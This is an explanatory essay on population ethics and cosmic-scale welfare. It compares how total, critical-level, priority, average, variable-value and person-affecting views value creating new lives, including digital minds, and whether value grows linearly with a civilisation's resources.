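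These answers assume an early start, which many participants thought unlikely. Their median probability that anyone would create a digital mind by 2040 was 40%. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. They also found no suitable rule for counting individuals, so they let participants decide how to count them. The forecasts are about how much welfare is possible, whether positive or negative. Participants had no consensus on whether digital minds' actual welfare would be positive, though they leaned slightly that way.

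Most participants doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years. They seem to expect the growth to come mainly from large numbers of more ordinary minds, which is the case where the proportionality argument is strongest.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, which avoids the question of whether they are conscious. He makes one estimate from the possible uses of such systems and another from trends in computer chips. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but that a 95% confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude. He expects demand to limit their number more than computing power does, because people may not want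 billions of AI companions and assistants even if they could afford them.

His headcount also overstates how much time these minds would spend running. He assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so a billion of them would run for as many hours as about 36 million minds that never stopped. He counts minds by the roles they fill for users, so if one model on one group of chips talked to users as a hundred different friends, he would count a hundred minds, although someone else might count one.

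Nobody has settled whether any present AI system has welfare. Bostrom and Shulman write that it is "not obvious" whether present systems are conscious to some degree. Shiller thinks current systems matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 4.5% that a digital mind with at least roughly human welfare capacity would exist by 2025. If present systems have no welfare, running a thousand times as many adds to total welfare only through what they do for humans and animals.

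## Ten billion people: make them richer or create more?

Suppose ten billion people exist, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. A planner can either raise all of them to 2 or create n new people, such as children or digital minds, each with a welfare of 1.5. Tarsney and Thomas use this choice to show how much depends on one's view of population ethics. Raising the existing people to 2 adds a fixed ten billion units of welfare. Creating new people adds 1.5n, which keeps growing as long as there are resources for more people.

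### What each view recommends

On the total view, creating n people is better than the raise once n passes 6.7 billion, and creating a trillion is 150 times as good. The main attraction is that a good life counts the same whoever else exists, so the planner can ignore everyone her choice doesn't affect. The main objection, apart from the Repugnant Conclusion, is how much people already alive could have to sacrifice. If creating the trillion meant lowering the welfare of all ten billion existing people from 1 to −100, the total would still rise from 10 billion to 500 billion.

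On a critical-level view with threshold α, each newcomer adds 1.5 − α. If α is 1, creating people is better once n passes 20 billion. If α is 1.4, n must pass 100 billion. If α is above 1.5, every newcomer makes the outcome worse.

The threshold also changes the best use of a fixed stock of resources, R. Under logarithmic welfare, adding a person lowers the others' total welfare by one unit, so the planner should stop adding people when a newcomer's welfare falls to 1 + α. Each person then consumes c = e^(1+α)·c0, and the highest attainable value is R/(e^(1+α)·c0). With α = 1, a stock of 1,000 supports 135 people with a welfare of 2 each, instead of 368 with a welfare of 1. Doubling the stock still doubles the value, but each unit of resources adds 37% as much as on the total view.

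A positive threshold ensures that lives barely worth living can't outweigh excellent ones, however many there are. But it also counts adding some good lives as a loss. With a threshold of 1, adding a thousand people with a welfare of 0.5 counts as a loss of 500, while adding a hundred people with a welfare of −1 counts as a loss of 200. The planner should then prefer to create the hundred people, whose lives are worse than nothing. Tarsney and Thomas call drawbacks of this kind "arguably greater" than the Repugnant Conclusion.

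Priority views give extra weight to people with low welfare, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's lifetime welfare. Raising a person from 1 to 2 then adds 0.41, and a new person at 1.5 adds 1.22, so creating people is better once n passes 3.4 billion. This threshold is lower than on the total view because the weighting shrinks the gains of people who already have some welfare. For the same reason, a hundred people with a welfare of 0.01 count for as much as one person with a welfare of 100, which anyone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept should find even harder to accept.

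On a priority view, value grows in proportion to the number of lives but more slowly than their length. For example, if each year adds one unit of welfare and a life's value is the square root of its total welfare, doubling the life's length multiplies its value by only about 1.41. Suppose that starting a life takes as many resources as sustaining it for 20 years. A planner maximising total value would then give everyone just 20 years and use the remaining resources to create more people. Applying the weighting to each year separately would avoid this result, but the view would no longer favour people whose lives as a whole go badly.

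On the average view, the raise is always better than creating the newcomers. The raise lifts the average to 2, while adding even a trillion trillion people at 1.5 can't lift it above 1.5. This fits the idea that a society isn't better just because it is bigger. But the view also implies that a world of ten miserable people improves when a slightly less miserable eleventh person is added.

Variable-value views are a compromise. In a simple version, the value of an outcome is average welfare multiplied by N/(N + K), where N is the number of people and K sets how soon extra lives lose their value. If K is 10 billion, raising existing people's welfare increases the value from 0.5 to 1, and creating people does better once n passes 20 billion. But the value never reaches 1.5, so creating people can never add more than twice as much value as raising welfare does. If K is only 1 billion, raising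 welfare brings the value to 1.82, and creating people never matches that.

Person-affecting views count making existing people richer as a gain of ten billion, but don't count creating new people as a gain at all. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues against such views but concedes that one case favours them. If a rich philanthropist could either cure blind people or pay others to have happy children, most of us would think the cure does more good, and it is hard to explain why without giving extra weight to people who already exist.

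The main difficulty is risk. Suppose one in a thousand of the trillion newcomers would have a welfare of −1.5. On an asymmetric view, which counts bad new lives but not good ones, creating them all is a loss of 1.5 billion units. The same reasoning counts against having any next generation, since some lives always go badly. Giving good new lives a reduced weight avoids this, but even at a weight of 1%, a trillion newcomers count for 15 billion units, more than the raise. Beckstead similarly argues that the far future would still matter a great deal at a weight of 1%.

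The table compares the six views. In the last two columns, welfare is logarithmic, c0 is 1, the threshold is 1, K is 100 people, and the person-affecting planner has ten existing people to look after.

| View | Creating people is better when n exceeds | Best value when R = 1,000 | Best value when R = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 6.7 billion | 368 | 736 |
| Critical-level | 20 billion | 135 | 271 |
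| Priority (square roots) | 3.4 billion | 429 | 858 |
| Average | never | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Variable-value | 20 billion | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| Person-affecting | never | 46.1 | 53.0 |

The views use different units, so only the growth along each row can be compared between them. Value doubles on the first three views and rises by 10%, 34% and 15% on the others. With a thousand times the original resources, the variable-value planner would get only about 5.5 times the original value.

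### How strangers change the average

If the ten billion people and the newcomers are the only ones who ever live, the average view favours the raise however large n becomes, so it seems to give a good reason to reject proportional growth. But Tarsney and Thomas prove that the verdict changes if there are enough other people whose lives stay the same whatever the planner does. They call these people the background population.

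Suppose the background contains z people with an average welfare of a. If the people who depend on the planner's choice number N and have a total welfare of T, the average over everyone is

a + (T − aN)/(N + z)

The numerator, T − aN, is the total value on a critical-level view with threshold a. The denominator is larger when the planner creates more people, which is why the average view undervalues creating them. As the background grows, the planner's choice affects the denominator less and less, and the ranking comes to depend on the numerator alone. The average view then ranks options as a critical-level view does, with the background's average as its threshold.

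The table shows the effect when the planner can create a trillion people and everyone in the background has a welfare of 0.

| Background population | Average after the raise | Average after creating a trillion people | Gain from creating ÷ gain from the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 100 billion | 0.18 | 1.36 | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 0.020 | 0.75 | 75 |
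| 100 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 149 |

On the average view, creating people is the better option once the background exceeds about 3.4 billion. As the background grows further, the ratio of that option's value to the alternative's approaches 150, which is the ratio on the total view.

If the background population's average welfare is 1, creating a trillion people becomes better than the raise once the background exceeds about 10.4 billion people. For an average welfare of a, the threshold is 5,100/(1,490 − 1,000a) billion people. It is about 57 billion when a is 1.4 and grows without limit as a approaches 1.49. Above 1.49, creating a trillion people is never better than the raise, however large the background is.

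If the background population is large enough and its average welfare is above 1.5, the average view counts adding the newcomers as a loss. Suppose the background contains 100 billion people with a welfare of 2. The overall average is 1.91 if the planner does nothing, 2 after the raise, and 1.54 after she creates the trillion. An average utilitarian (someone who accepts the average view) may therefore have to find out how happy distant strangers are before deciding whether to create anybody. A critical-level view with a threshold of 2 also counts the newcomers as a loss, of 0.5 each and 500 billion in total.

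Variable-value views converge in the same way. The simple version with K = 10 billion gives the same numbers as the average view would with 10 billion extra people at a welfare of 0, so it in effect includes a small background population. But no single background size is large enough for all variable-value views, because some stay close to the total view until the population is enormous.

Many egalitarian views also converge, but on a priority view. One exception weights people by rank, from worst off to best off, with each person getting a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below. With a large background population, it can imply that adding one excellent life, just short of the best in existence, does so much harm that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy".

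### How large the real background is

Roughly 100 billion humans have ever lived. If their average welfare was below about 1.4, they alone are enough to make the average view favour the trillion newcomers in the ten-billion-person example.

Animals make the background population much larger. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that one in ten died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals in total. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. They consider both figures conservative because most wild animals live much less than ten years.

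There may also be life elsewhere. The universe appears to be at least 154 times as large as the part humans could ever reach, so if life is common, more than 99% of it is beyond human influence. Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of other civilisations entirely speculative and put much less weight on it than on past animals.

Nobody knows the average welfare of all these creatures. If most are small animals that die young, the average is probably close to zero, and may be slightly negative if they suffer more than they enjoy. The average view would then resemble the total view, except that if the average is negative, it would count adding some slightly bad lives as an improvement. If most are members of advanced civilisations, the average could be very high or very low.

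Tarsney and Thomas apply this to the risk of a catastrophe that prevents most future people from existing. They suppose that ten billion people live now at welfare 1, 10^17 could live later at welfare 2, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. With no background population, the average view gives the present generation little reason to make sacrifices to reduce the risk. A background population of 10^13 with an average welfare of 0 makes reducing it about 2,000 times as important, and one of 10^20 makes it ten million times as important. In the last case, lowering the risk by one in 100 million would be worth about a fifth of the present generation's welfare, almost exactly as on a critical-level view with a threshold of 0.

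On the average view, the importance of preventing the catastrophe is proportional to the number of future people only if the background is larger than the population at stake. The smaller background doesn't meet this condition. When the background is much smaller than the possible future population, the importance depends on the size of the background, and adding more future people hardly changes it. Past animals would be a large enough background for ten billion people choosing whether to create a trillion, but possibly not for a civilisation deciding whether to fill a galaxy.

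### Leaving out animals and the past

A defender of the average view could reply that a mouse should count for less than a human in measuring population size. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests a weight of one-fiftieth for mice. Even if all past mammals had that weight, the background would still be about 10^16. Tarsney and Thomas also try weighting animals by lifespan and by number of cortical neurons, of which humans have about 2,875 times as many as mice. With these weights, even if every past mammal were a mouse, the background would be about 10^13, a thousand times the present human population. They add that unequal weights conflict with the idea that ethics should consider everyone's interests equally.

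A more natural objection is that the past is over. Few people would consider how happy the ancient Egyptians were when deciding whether to have a child. A planner could therefore apply the average view only to people her choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the simplest reason for acting on such a view, that doing so makes the world as a whole better. An action could raise the average among future people while lowering it among everyone who ever lives.

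They also show that ignoring the past leads people with the same values to work against each other. Suppose Anna and Ben each want the highest average welfare among people who live from the time of their own choice onwards. Anna chooses first, between creating one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Ben chooses, and one with a welfare of −1, who will live after he chooses. Ben then chooses between creating three people with a welfare of 5 each and one with a welfare of 6.

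If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that finished life and create the one person at 6, which gives Anna an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that life, and he will create the three people because the average is then 3.5 instead of 2.5. So Anna creates the person with the bad life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which has an average of 3.75 for Anna and 5 for Ben. They could avoid this with a binding agreement, but people who live centuries apart can't make one.

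Ignoring the past may not shrink the background enough. Most decisions have little effect on how many wild animals will live over the next hundred years or how well their lives will go, even if they change which animals are born. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that this future background contains at least 10^12 mammals.

These replies are persuasive if you already accept the average view. But someone could also conclude that the view was a mistake, since its appeal was that it didn't favour ever larger populations. The average view also shares the drawbacks of critical-level views. If a large background population has an average welfare of 1, it implies that adding a hundred people at −1 is better than adding a thousand at 0.5, just as the critical-level view with a threshold of 1 does.

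This dependence on strangers would also make average utilitarians easy to manipulate. In an earlier version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas imagine that the Andromeda galaxy belongs to total utilitarians who can send messages to the Milky Way but can't travel there. If the Andromedans bred huge numbers of tiny animals with almost no welfare and sent proof of it, average utilitarians in the Milky Way would start to behave as the total view recommends. With no other background population, 3.4 billion such animals would be enough to change the planner's choice in the ten-billion-person example. This wouldn't work on total utilitarians, because strangers' welfare makes no difference to what they should do.

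### Beckstead's argument against diminishing value

Beckstead objects more generally to views on which additional good lives are worth less once there have been enough of them, including views that set an upper limit. He starts with two cases that seem to support such views. In the first, civilisation has lasted a billion years on Earth, the sun is about to make the planet uninhabitable, and people can settle one other planet for another billion years. In the second, civilisation has spread through much of the galaxy and lasted 100 trillion years, and people can likewise settle one more planet for a final billion years. The additional lives are equally good in both cases, but settling the planet seems much more important in the first.

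Beckstead suspects that this is a mistake about proportions. In one experiment, people chose between two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera. They preferred the one in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000. A billion years may similarly seem unimportant next to 100 trillion, even though the comparison doesn't change how many people would live in that billion years. He says it would take further tests to show that this explains the intuition.

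His other cases count more directly against diminishing value. Suppose governments decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a vast and happy civilisation lived billions of years ago in an unreachable region of space. If good lives have diminishing value, this discovery makes protecting future people much less important, but hardly anyone would cancel the project because of it.

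The discovery might not change which project the governments should choose, because everything else they could do for people might also be worth 1% of what it was. Beckstead accepts that this can happen when the value of extra lives has already fallen as far as it will, but he points out that some comparisons would change. Many people think they may give their own interests extra weight against the good of others. If learning about a distant civilisation reduced the value of helping the poor but not the value of one's own holiday, it could make ignoring the poor permissible, even though such a discovery shouldn't affect our moral duties.

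One could also hold that extra lives lose value only when they are added to people living at the same time, so that a later generation would count in full. Beckstead replies with the case of Sam, whose parents can have him now or in a less crowded future. His life would be somewhat better if he were born now, and the timing affects nobody else. Yet on this view it could be better to delay his birth. Relativity raises another problem. Whether two distant civilisations exist at the same time can depend on how fast an observer is moving, and it would be odd if their value depended on that too.

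The asteroid case is the most convincing of these. It also counts against the average view, because on that view, discovering a civilisation happier than future people would be could be a reason not to create them. The total, critical-level and priority views avoid this problem because on them the value of a new life doesn't depend on how happy people were long ago. This is also why value can grow in proportion to resources on all three views.

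### What people believe about adding lives

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On the whole, participants thought it was good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one, although philosophers often assume that most people are neutral about creating happy lives. Participants also cared about both total and average welfare. Given a world of suffering people, they preferred to add more suffering people if this raised the average, which is the implication that philosophers usually cite against the average view. When prompted to reflect, they preferred the better total more strongly.

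An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues review, also found little support for a strict asymmetry. He asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the child's future happiness and suffering both mattered morally, and only 15% thought suffering mattered but happiness didn't.

Many people seem to give suffering more weight than happiness. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 474 Americans each answered one of two questions. Some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, and said what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. Others imagined that everyone in the world was extremely happy some of the time and extremely unhappy the rest, and said what percentage of the time would have to be happy. The average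 answer to both questions was about 75%. Participants may have thought that torture, the example of unhappiness, was more intense than falling in love, the example of happiness. A follow-up to the first question used a scale from −100 to +100 to make the two comparable. The average was still 72% when both feelings were extreme, and 65% when both were mild.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a much higher figure from the same research. When asked whether they would push a button to create a new world, people wanted about 100 happy lives for every unhappy one. By that standard, they would refuse to create the trillion newcomers if even 2% were unhappy. The organisation campaigns against suffering, so it has a reason to emphasise this result. People may also demand more of a world they would be responsible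 for creating than of one that already exists.

People's answers to such questions are hard to interpret. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* objected that participants might be thinking about parents and society instead of the new person. Someone who says that adding a happy child is good may mean that it is good for the family. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, the reviewer Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. He expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between, and thinks they might favour the asymmetry more when it helps them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

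Another survey by Spears comes closer to the planner's choice. Participants ranked a population of ten billion against one of "many more". If everyone had an excellent life, 46% preferred the larger population, but only 35% did if everyone had a good one. If everyone had a bad life, 69% preferred the smaller population. Only 12% were indifferent to size in every case, as the average view requires. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so they may have doubted that so many people could live well, even though they were told to assume this.

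## A civilisation with billions of galaxies

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has about 10^13 stars. If an average star can support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster can hold 10^23 of them at a time. It could hold 10^38 emulated people if the stars' energy were used for computing instead. Bostrom assumes that each star could power 10^42 operations a second and that a human mind needs 10^17, which gives 10^25 emulated people per star.

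Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes stars beyond the supercluster. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, and probes at 99% of it could reach 2 × 10^20. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^58 emulated people could live over the whole future. His figure for biological people is 10^35, assuming a tenth of the stars have a planet that can hold a billion people for a billion years. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) uses a larger count of 10^22 stars for the affectable universe, which is everything a civilisation starting now could reach at the speed of light. The last row of the table applies Bostrom's 2003 assumptions to that count.

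| Region | Stars | Biological humans at one time | Emulated people at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 1 | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| Virgo Supercluster | 10^13 | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Affectable universe | 10^22 | 10^32 | 10^47 |

The estimate changes by a factor of 10^15 depending on whether the people are biological or digital, far more than it changes depending on whether the civilisation has one supercluster or the whole affectable universe.

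Population is proportional to the number of stars here only because the calculation gives every star the same population. MacAskill expects something similar in reality because the universe is roughly uniform at large scales, so twice the volume contains about twice the matter and energy. A larger civilisation might gain from specialisation and trade, but he assumes such gains no longer matter at that size.

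### Light speed, expansion and energy

The expansion of space is accelerating, so even a ship travelling at the speed of light could never reach most of the galaxies visible today. Distance would also cut settlements off from one another. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if settlers advance at 26% of light speed, half of the volume they eventually occupy can never signal the home galaxy. At a fraction v of light speed, the share that can still signal home is 1/(1 + v)³, which falls to about an eighth for settlers moving at nearly the speed of light.

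This isolation makes proportional growth more plausible. The earlier argument about two copies of a population assumed that the copies wouldn't interfere with each other, and groups of galaxies that can't exchange signals can't interfere. But they can't share inventions or music either, so the extra welfare from shared ideas would stop growing.

Other civilisations might claim part of the region first. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilisation would imply some limit on our own expansion. Such a limit would reduce the stock of resources, R, without changing how welfare grows with R.

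A star's energy output limits how much computing it can power. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 joules a second, enough for roughly 10^47 erasures a second. Bostrom's 10^42 operations are well below that. At a given temperature, the minimum energy is the same for every erasure, so twice the energy allows twice as many erasures.

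Time is also limited. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that every civilisation must eventually end if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and that it is implausible for material life to last forever in any universe. The stars may burn out long before that limit matters. Longer lives would therefore eventually compete with new ones for a finite number of life-years.

### One 20-billionth of the best future

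The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that if value is linear in resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. They assume that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value.

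On a linear view, a mostly great future must use most available resources and use them extremely well. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to produce far more value per unit of resources than almost any others. If settlers filled all 20 billion galaxies but used them at a thousandth of the best possible efficiency, they would create only as much value as 20 million perfectly used galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if, like this one, it counts few likely futures as mostly great.

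They classify views by whether value has a ceiling. On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good an outcome could be, and the highest achievable value may grow in proportion to resources (linear), faster (superlinear) or more slowly (sublinear). On a bounded view, value can't pass a fixed limit, however many resources there are. They set aside superlinear views, which would accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner, and unbounded sublinear views, which they think combine the problems of linear and bounded views.

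Even on the total view, returns might diminish in practice. MacAskill gives the example of a planner who wants the highest chance of creating infinite value. She would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to her chance of success. But he doubts this shows that returns would diminish, because if infinite value is possible, she may still want to create as much of it as she can.

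### A certain utopia or a small chance of something larger

The main argument for a ceiling comes from gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people at any time, all free, peaceful and wonderfully happy, who stay within one solar system. The alternative is a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, which has at least 90% of the best feasible value, and otherwise extinction. If the utopia makes equally good use of its one star out of 10^22, the gamble is almost 10^17 times as valuable on a linear view.

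Most people would consider it mad to prefer the gamble, and the problem doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a short summary of the essay, uses a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. This gamble has twice the expected welfare of the certain utopia, but a 90% risk of extinction.

Someone with a linear view could refuse to take such gambles. MacAskill notes that a ranking of outcomes is compatible with a moral rule against risking everything on a long shot. He still thinks something is wrong with valuing the long shot so highly.

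Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) gives a counterargument. Suppose someone can trade a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare. The trade looks good, and so does each further trade on the same terms. It is hard to say which trade would be the first mistake, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10^22.

This argument gives less support to the 0.001% gamble than it seems to. Going from one star to 10^22 takes only 22 tenfold steps, and if each trade has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all 22 succeed is still 98%. For that chance to fall to 0.001%, each trade would have to offer about a 59% chance of ten times as much and a 41% chance of extinction, and many people would refuse the first such trade.

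### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if the value of the universe has a ceiling, value would still be almost linear in humanity's resources. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, the curve of value against resources is nearly straight.

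For example, let the value of the universe be W/(W + K), where W is its total welfare, measured in flourishing galaxies, and K is the amount of welfare at which value reaches half its ceiling. Suppose that K is 10^15 and other civilisations already fill 10^15 galaxies. If humanity fills 10 billion more, value rises by about 0.0000025. The next 10 billion add only 0.001% less than the first. This reasoning resembles Tarsney and Thomas's theorem about large background populations, but it applies to any smooth curve with a ceiling.

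The argument is less secure if the ceiling is easier to approach and humanity might be alone. If K is only a billion galaxies and others fill 10^15 galaxies, the universe is already so close to its ceiling that humanity can add at most 0.00000000002. If there is nobody else, humanity can add 0.95. Even if the chance of being alone is only 1%, someone maximising expected value should therefore base their choice almost entirely on that possibility. If humanity is alone, the first 10 billion galaxies add 0.91 and the next 10 billion add only 0.04. The argument therefore holds only if other civilisations are all but certain to exist, or if the ceiling is too high for a lone civilisation to approach.

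### A low ceiling on what humanity adds

A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Value then levels off early if the ceiling is low enough. The table shows the share of the highest achievable value that humanity gets by filling different amounts of space. The last two columns use the same kind of curve as before, but W now includes only what humanity adds.

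| What humanity fills | Linear view, or a high ceiling on the whole universe | Ceiling on humanity's difference, K = 1 billion galaxies | Ceiling on humanity's difference, K = one solar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solar system | 10^-22 | 2 × 10^-21 | 50% |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10^-11 | 10^-9 | almost 100% |
| 1 billion galaxies | 5% | 52.5% | almost 100% |
| 10 billion galaxies | 50% | 95% | almost 100% |
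| 20 billion galaxies | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last column fits the intuition that a happy society in one solar system is already mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to a ceiling like this for several reasons.

One problem with putting a ceiling on the value of the difference we make is that it can favour an option that is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of welfare. A safe policy adds 10 units either way, so the total will be 10 or 20. A risky policy adds 20 units if the rest is empty and only 1 if it isn't, so the total will be 20 or 11. The risky policy is better for the universe because it offers the same chance of 20 and replaces a total of 10 with 11. But if a difference of d is worth d/(d + 10), the safe policy scores 0.5 and the risky one 0.38. The safe policy scores higher because the ceiling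 reduces the value of adding 20 units, even though they are most needed when the rest of the universe is empty.

Another difficulty is how to combine good and bad lives. If good and bad each have their own ceiling, a tiny amount of suffering can cancel much of the value of an enormous future. If K is one solar system, a civilisation that filled 10^22 star systems with good lives would score almost 1 for them, but a single bad system would subtract 0.5. That system would be as small a share of the civilisation as four millionths of a cent is of the world's wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion.

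Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling makes the result too sensitive to small changes. A million galaxies of suffering and enough happy galaxies to cancel them out would together be worth nothing, and adding one small utopia would then make the whole future mostly great. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, a small risk may be enough to make extinction preferable. Suppose the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Extinction is then better than a gamble between the two if the chance of the worst is more than about 1 in 10,000.

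The objection about the safe and risky policies is the most serious, because it applies however one combines good and bad. Suffering in one star system makes a near-best future harder to reach, but it doesn't restore linear returns, because another galaxy of happy lives adds almost nothing once the value of the good lives is close to its ceiling.

A low ceiling on value would also mean that nearly any good society that survived was close to the best possible, which could make preventing extinction far more important than improving the future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that bounded value does not adequately justify focusing only on existential risk, which includes extinction and other catastrophes that would destroy nearly all of the future's value.

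### Being unsure whether value has a ceiling

Someone might give equal credence to one linear view and two bounded views. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on the linear view and 0.8 on each bounded view. The average is 0.53, so the utopia is better than any gamble between the best future and extinction in which the best future has less than a 53% chance.

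That average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this assumption leads to absurd results. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If we averaged this way, that discovery should have cut the linear view's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill find other methods more plausible, which give the linear view more influence over choices between good futures. But they don't draw a firm conclusion, because which options come out best depends on the method.

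### Whether "linear in resources" is the right question

In March 2025, the EA Forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), a debate on whether it is better to reduce the chance of human extinction or to increase the value of futures in which humanity survives. It included the *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written discussion with invited guests such as MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, where one question was whether value is linear in resources.

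One participant doubted that it was useful to ask how value grows with resources. For a fixed population, more resources presumably bring diminishing returns, while doubling the population might double the value without clearly counting as a doubling of resources. In this view, the important question is whether some achievable futures are many orders of magnitude better than the one we should expect. That could be true even if value has an upper limit, as long as that limit is high enough.

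The reply was that twice as many people would need about twice the resources, and that longer lives could make welfare grow almost in proportion to resources even with a fixed population. The reply accepted the point about high ceilings in principle. But people tend to believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions, and those suggest one so low that a utopia in our solar system would already be more than halfway to it.

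If K is a billion galaxies, value eventually levels off, but a flourishing Milky Way still achieves only about a billionth of what is possible. Much of the curve's shape therefore doesn't matter when deciding how much effort to put into improving the future, but it does matter when dividing up galaxies, because it determines whether the last billion are worth as much as the first.

MacAskill also pointed out that value on the average view can be linear in resources. If one being's welfare grows in proportion to what it consumes, a planner can give it everything, and with a fixed number of people, average welfare then grows in proportion to resources too. The slow growth on the average view in the earlier table depended on the assumption that nobody's welfare grows this way.

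### A ceiling for each kind of life

On a linear view, the best future probably consists of one extremely efficient kind of life or experience, copied as many times as physics allows. *The Saturation View*, a draft by MacAskill based on work with Tarsney, proposes a bounded view on which such a future is far from ideal. This view caps the total value of similar experiences, so near-copies eventually add almost nothing, while a different kind of good experience still adds a lot. The second copy has almost as much value as the first, unlike on the view that exact duplicates count for nothing.

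The value of a given kind of experience grows almost in proportion to its welfare until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. In one formula in the draft, the value is x/(1 + x^10)^(1/10), where x is the welfare of experiences of that kind and the value can't exceed 1. Raising x from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the value almost exactly. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 87%, but going from 1 to 2 adds only 7%. A planner with more resources can therefore keep total value growing by adding new kinds of experience, until few worthwhile kinds remain.

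Because total value has a ceiling, a sufficiently small chance of a vast future can't outweigh a guaranteed good one. But the 0.001% gamble could still be better than the common-sense utopia. MacAskill suggests that approaching the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If so, 100 billion people living recognisably human lives might achieve much less than 0.001% of what is possible. In his follow-up post, also called *The Saturation View*, he says that even a future of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all broadly human.

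The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing copies of the best life with a variety of slightly worse lives makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake already accepts such trade-offs. He also thinks most people would choose a long life of varied joys over endless repetition of their best moment, even if they could never get bored.

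He thinks the strongest argument against the view concerns suffering. If the disvalue of similar suffering also has a limit, then in a world that already contains enough of it, one barely positive life could outweigh a vast amount of additional suffering. If the disvalue has no limit, tiny risks of enormous suffering dominate every decision, and the view loses much of its advantage over linear views.

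A reader of the follow-up post pointed out that an infinite universe might already contain every possible kind of experience infinitely many times. Every kind would then have reached its ceiling, and nothing we did could add value. According to the draft, we may well live in such a universe, and the preferred solution is to use infinitely small numbers, so that one more happy life still makes the world better by an infinitesimal amount.

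## One ten-thousandth of all resources for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and super-beneficiaries:

- Policy A: humans get everything.
- Policy B: super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Policy C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B on the total view. From an ordinary human perspective, they think it may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. If both figures are right, C is a very good compromise. Suppose the two sides would otherwise fight, each with an even chance of taking everything. Fighting would then be worth about 50% of the best outcome to each side, while C would be worth about 99.99% to one and more than 90% to the other.

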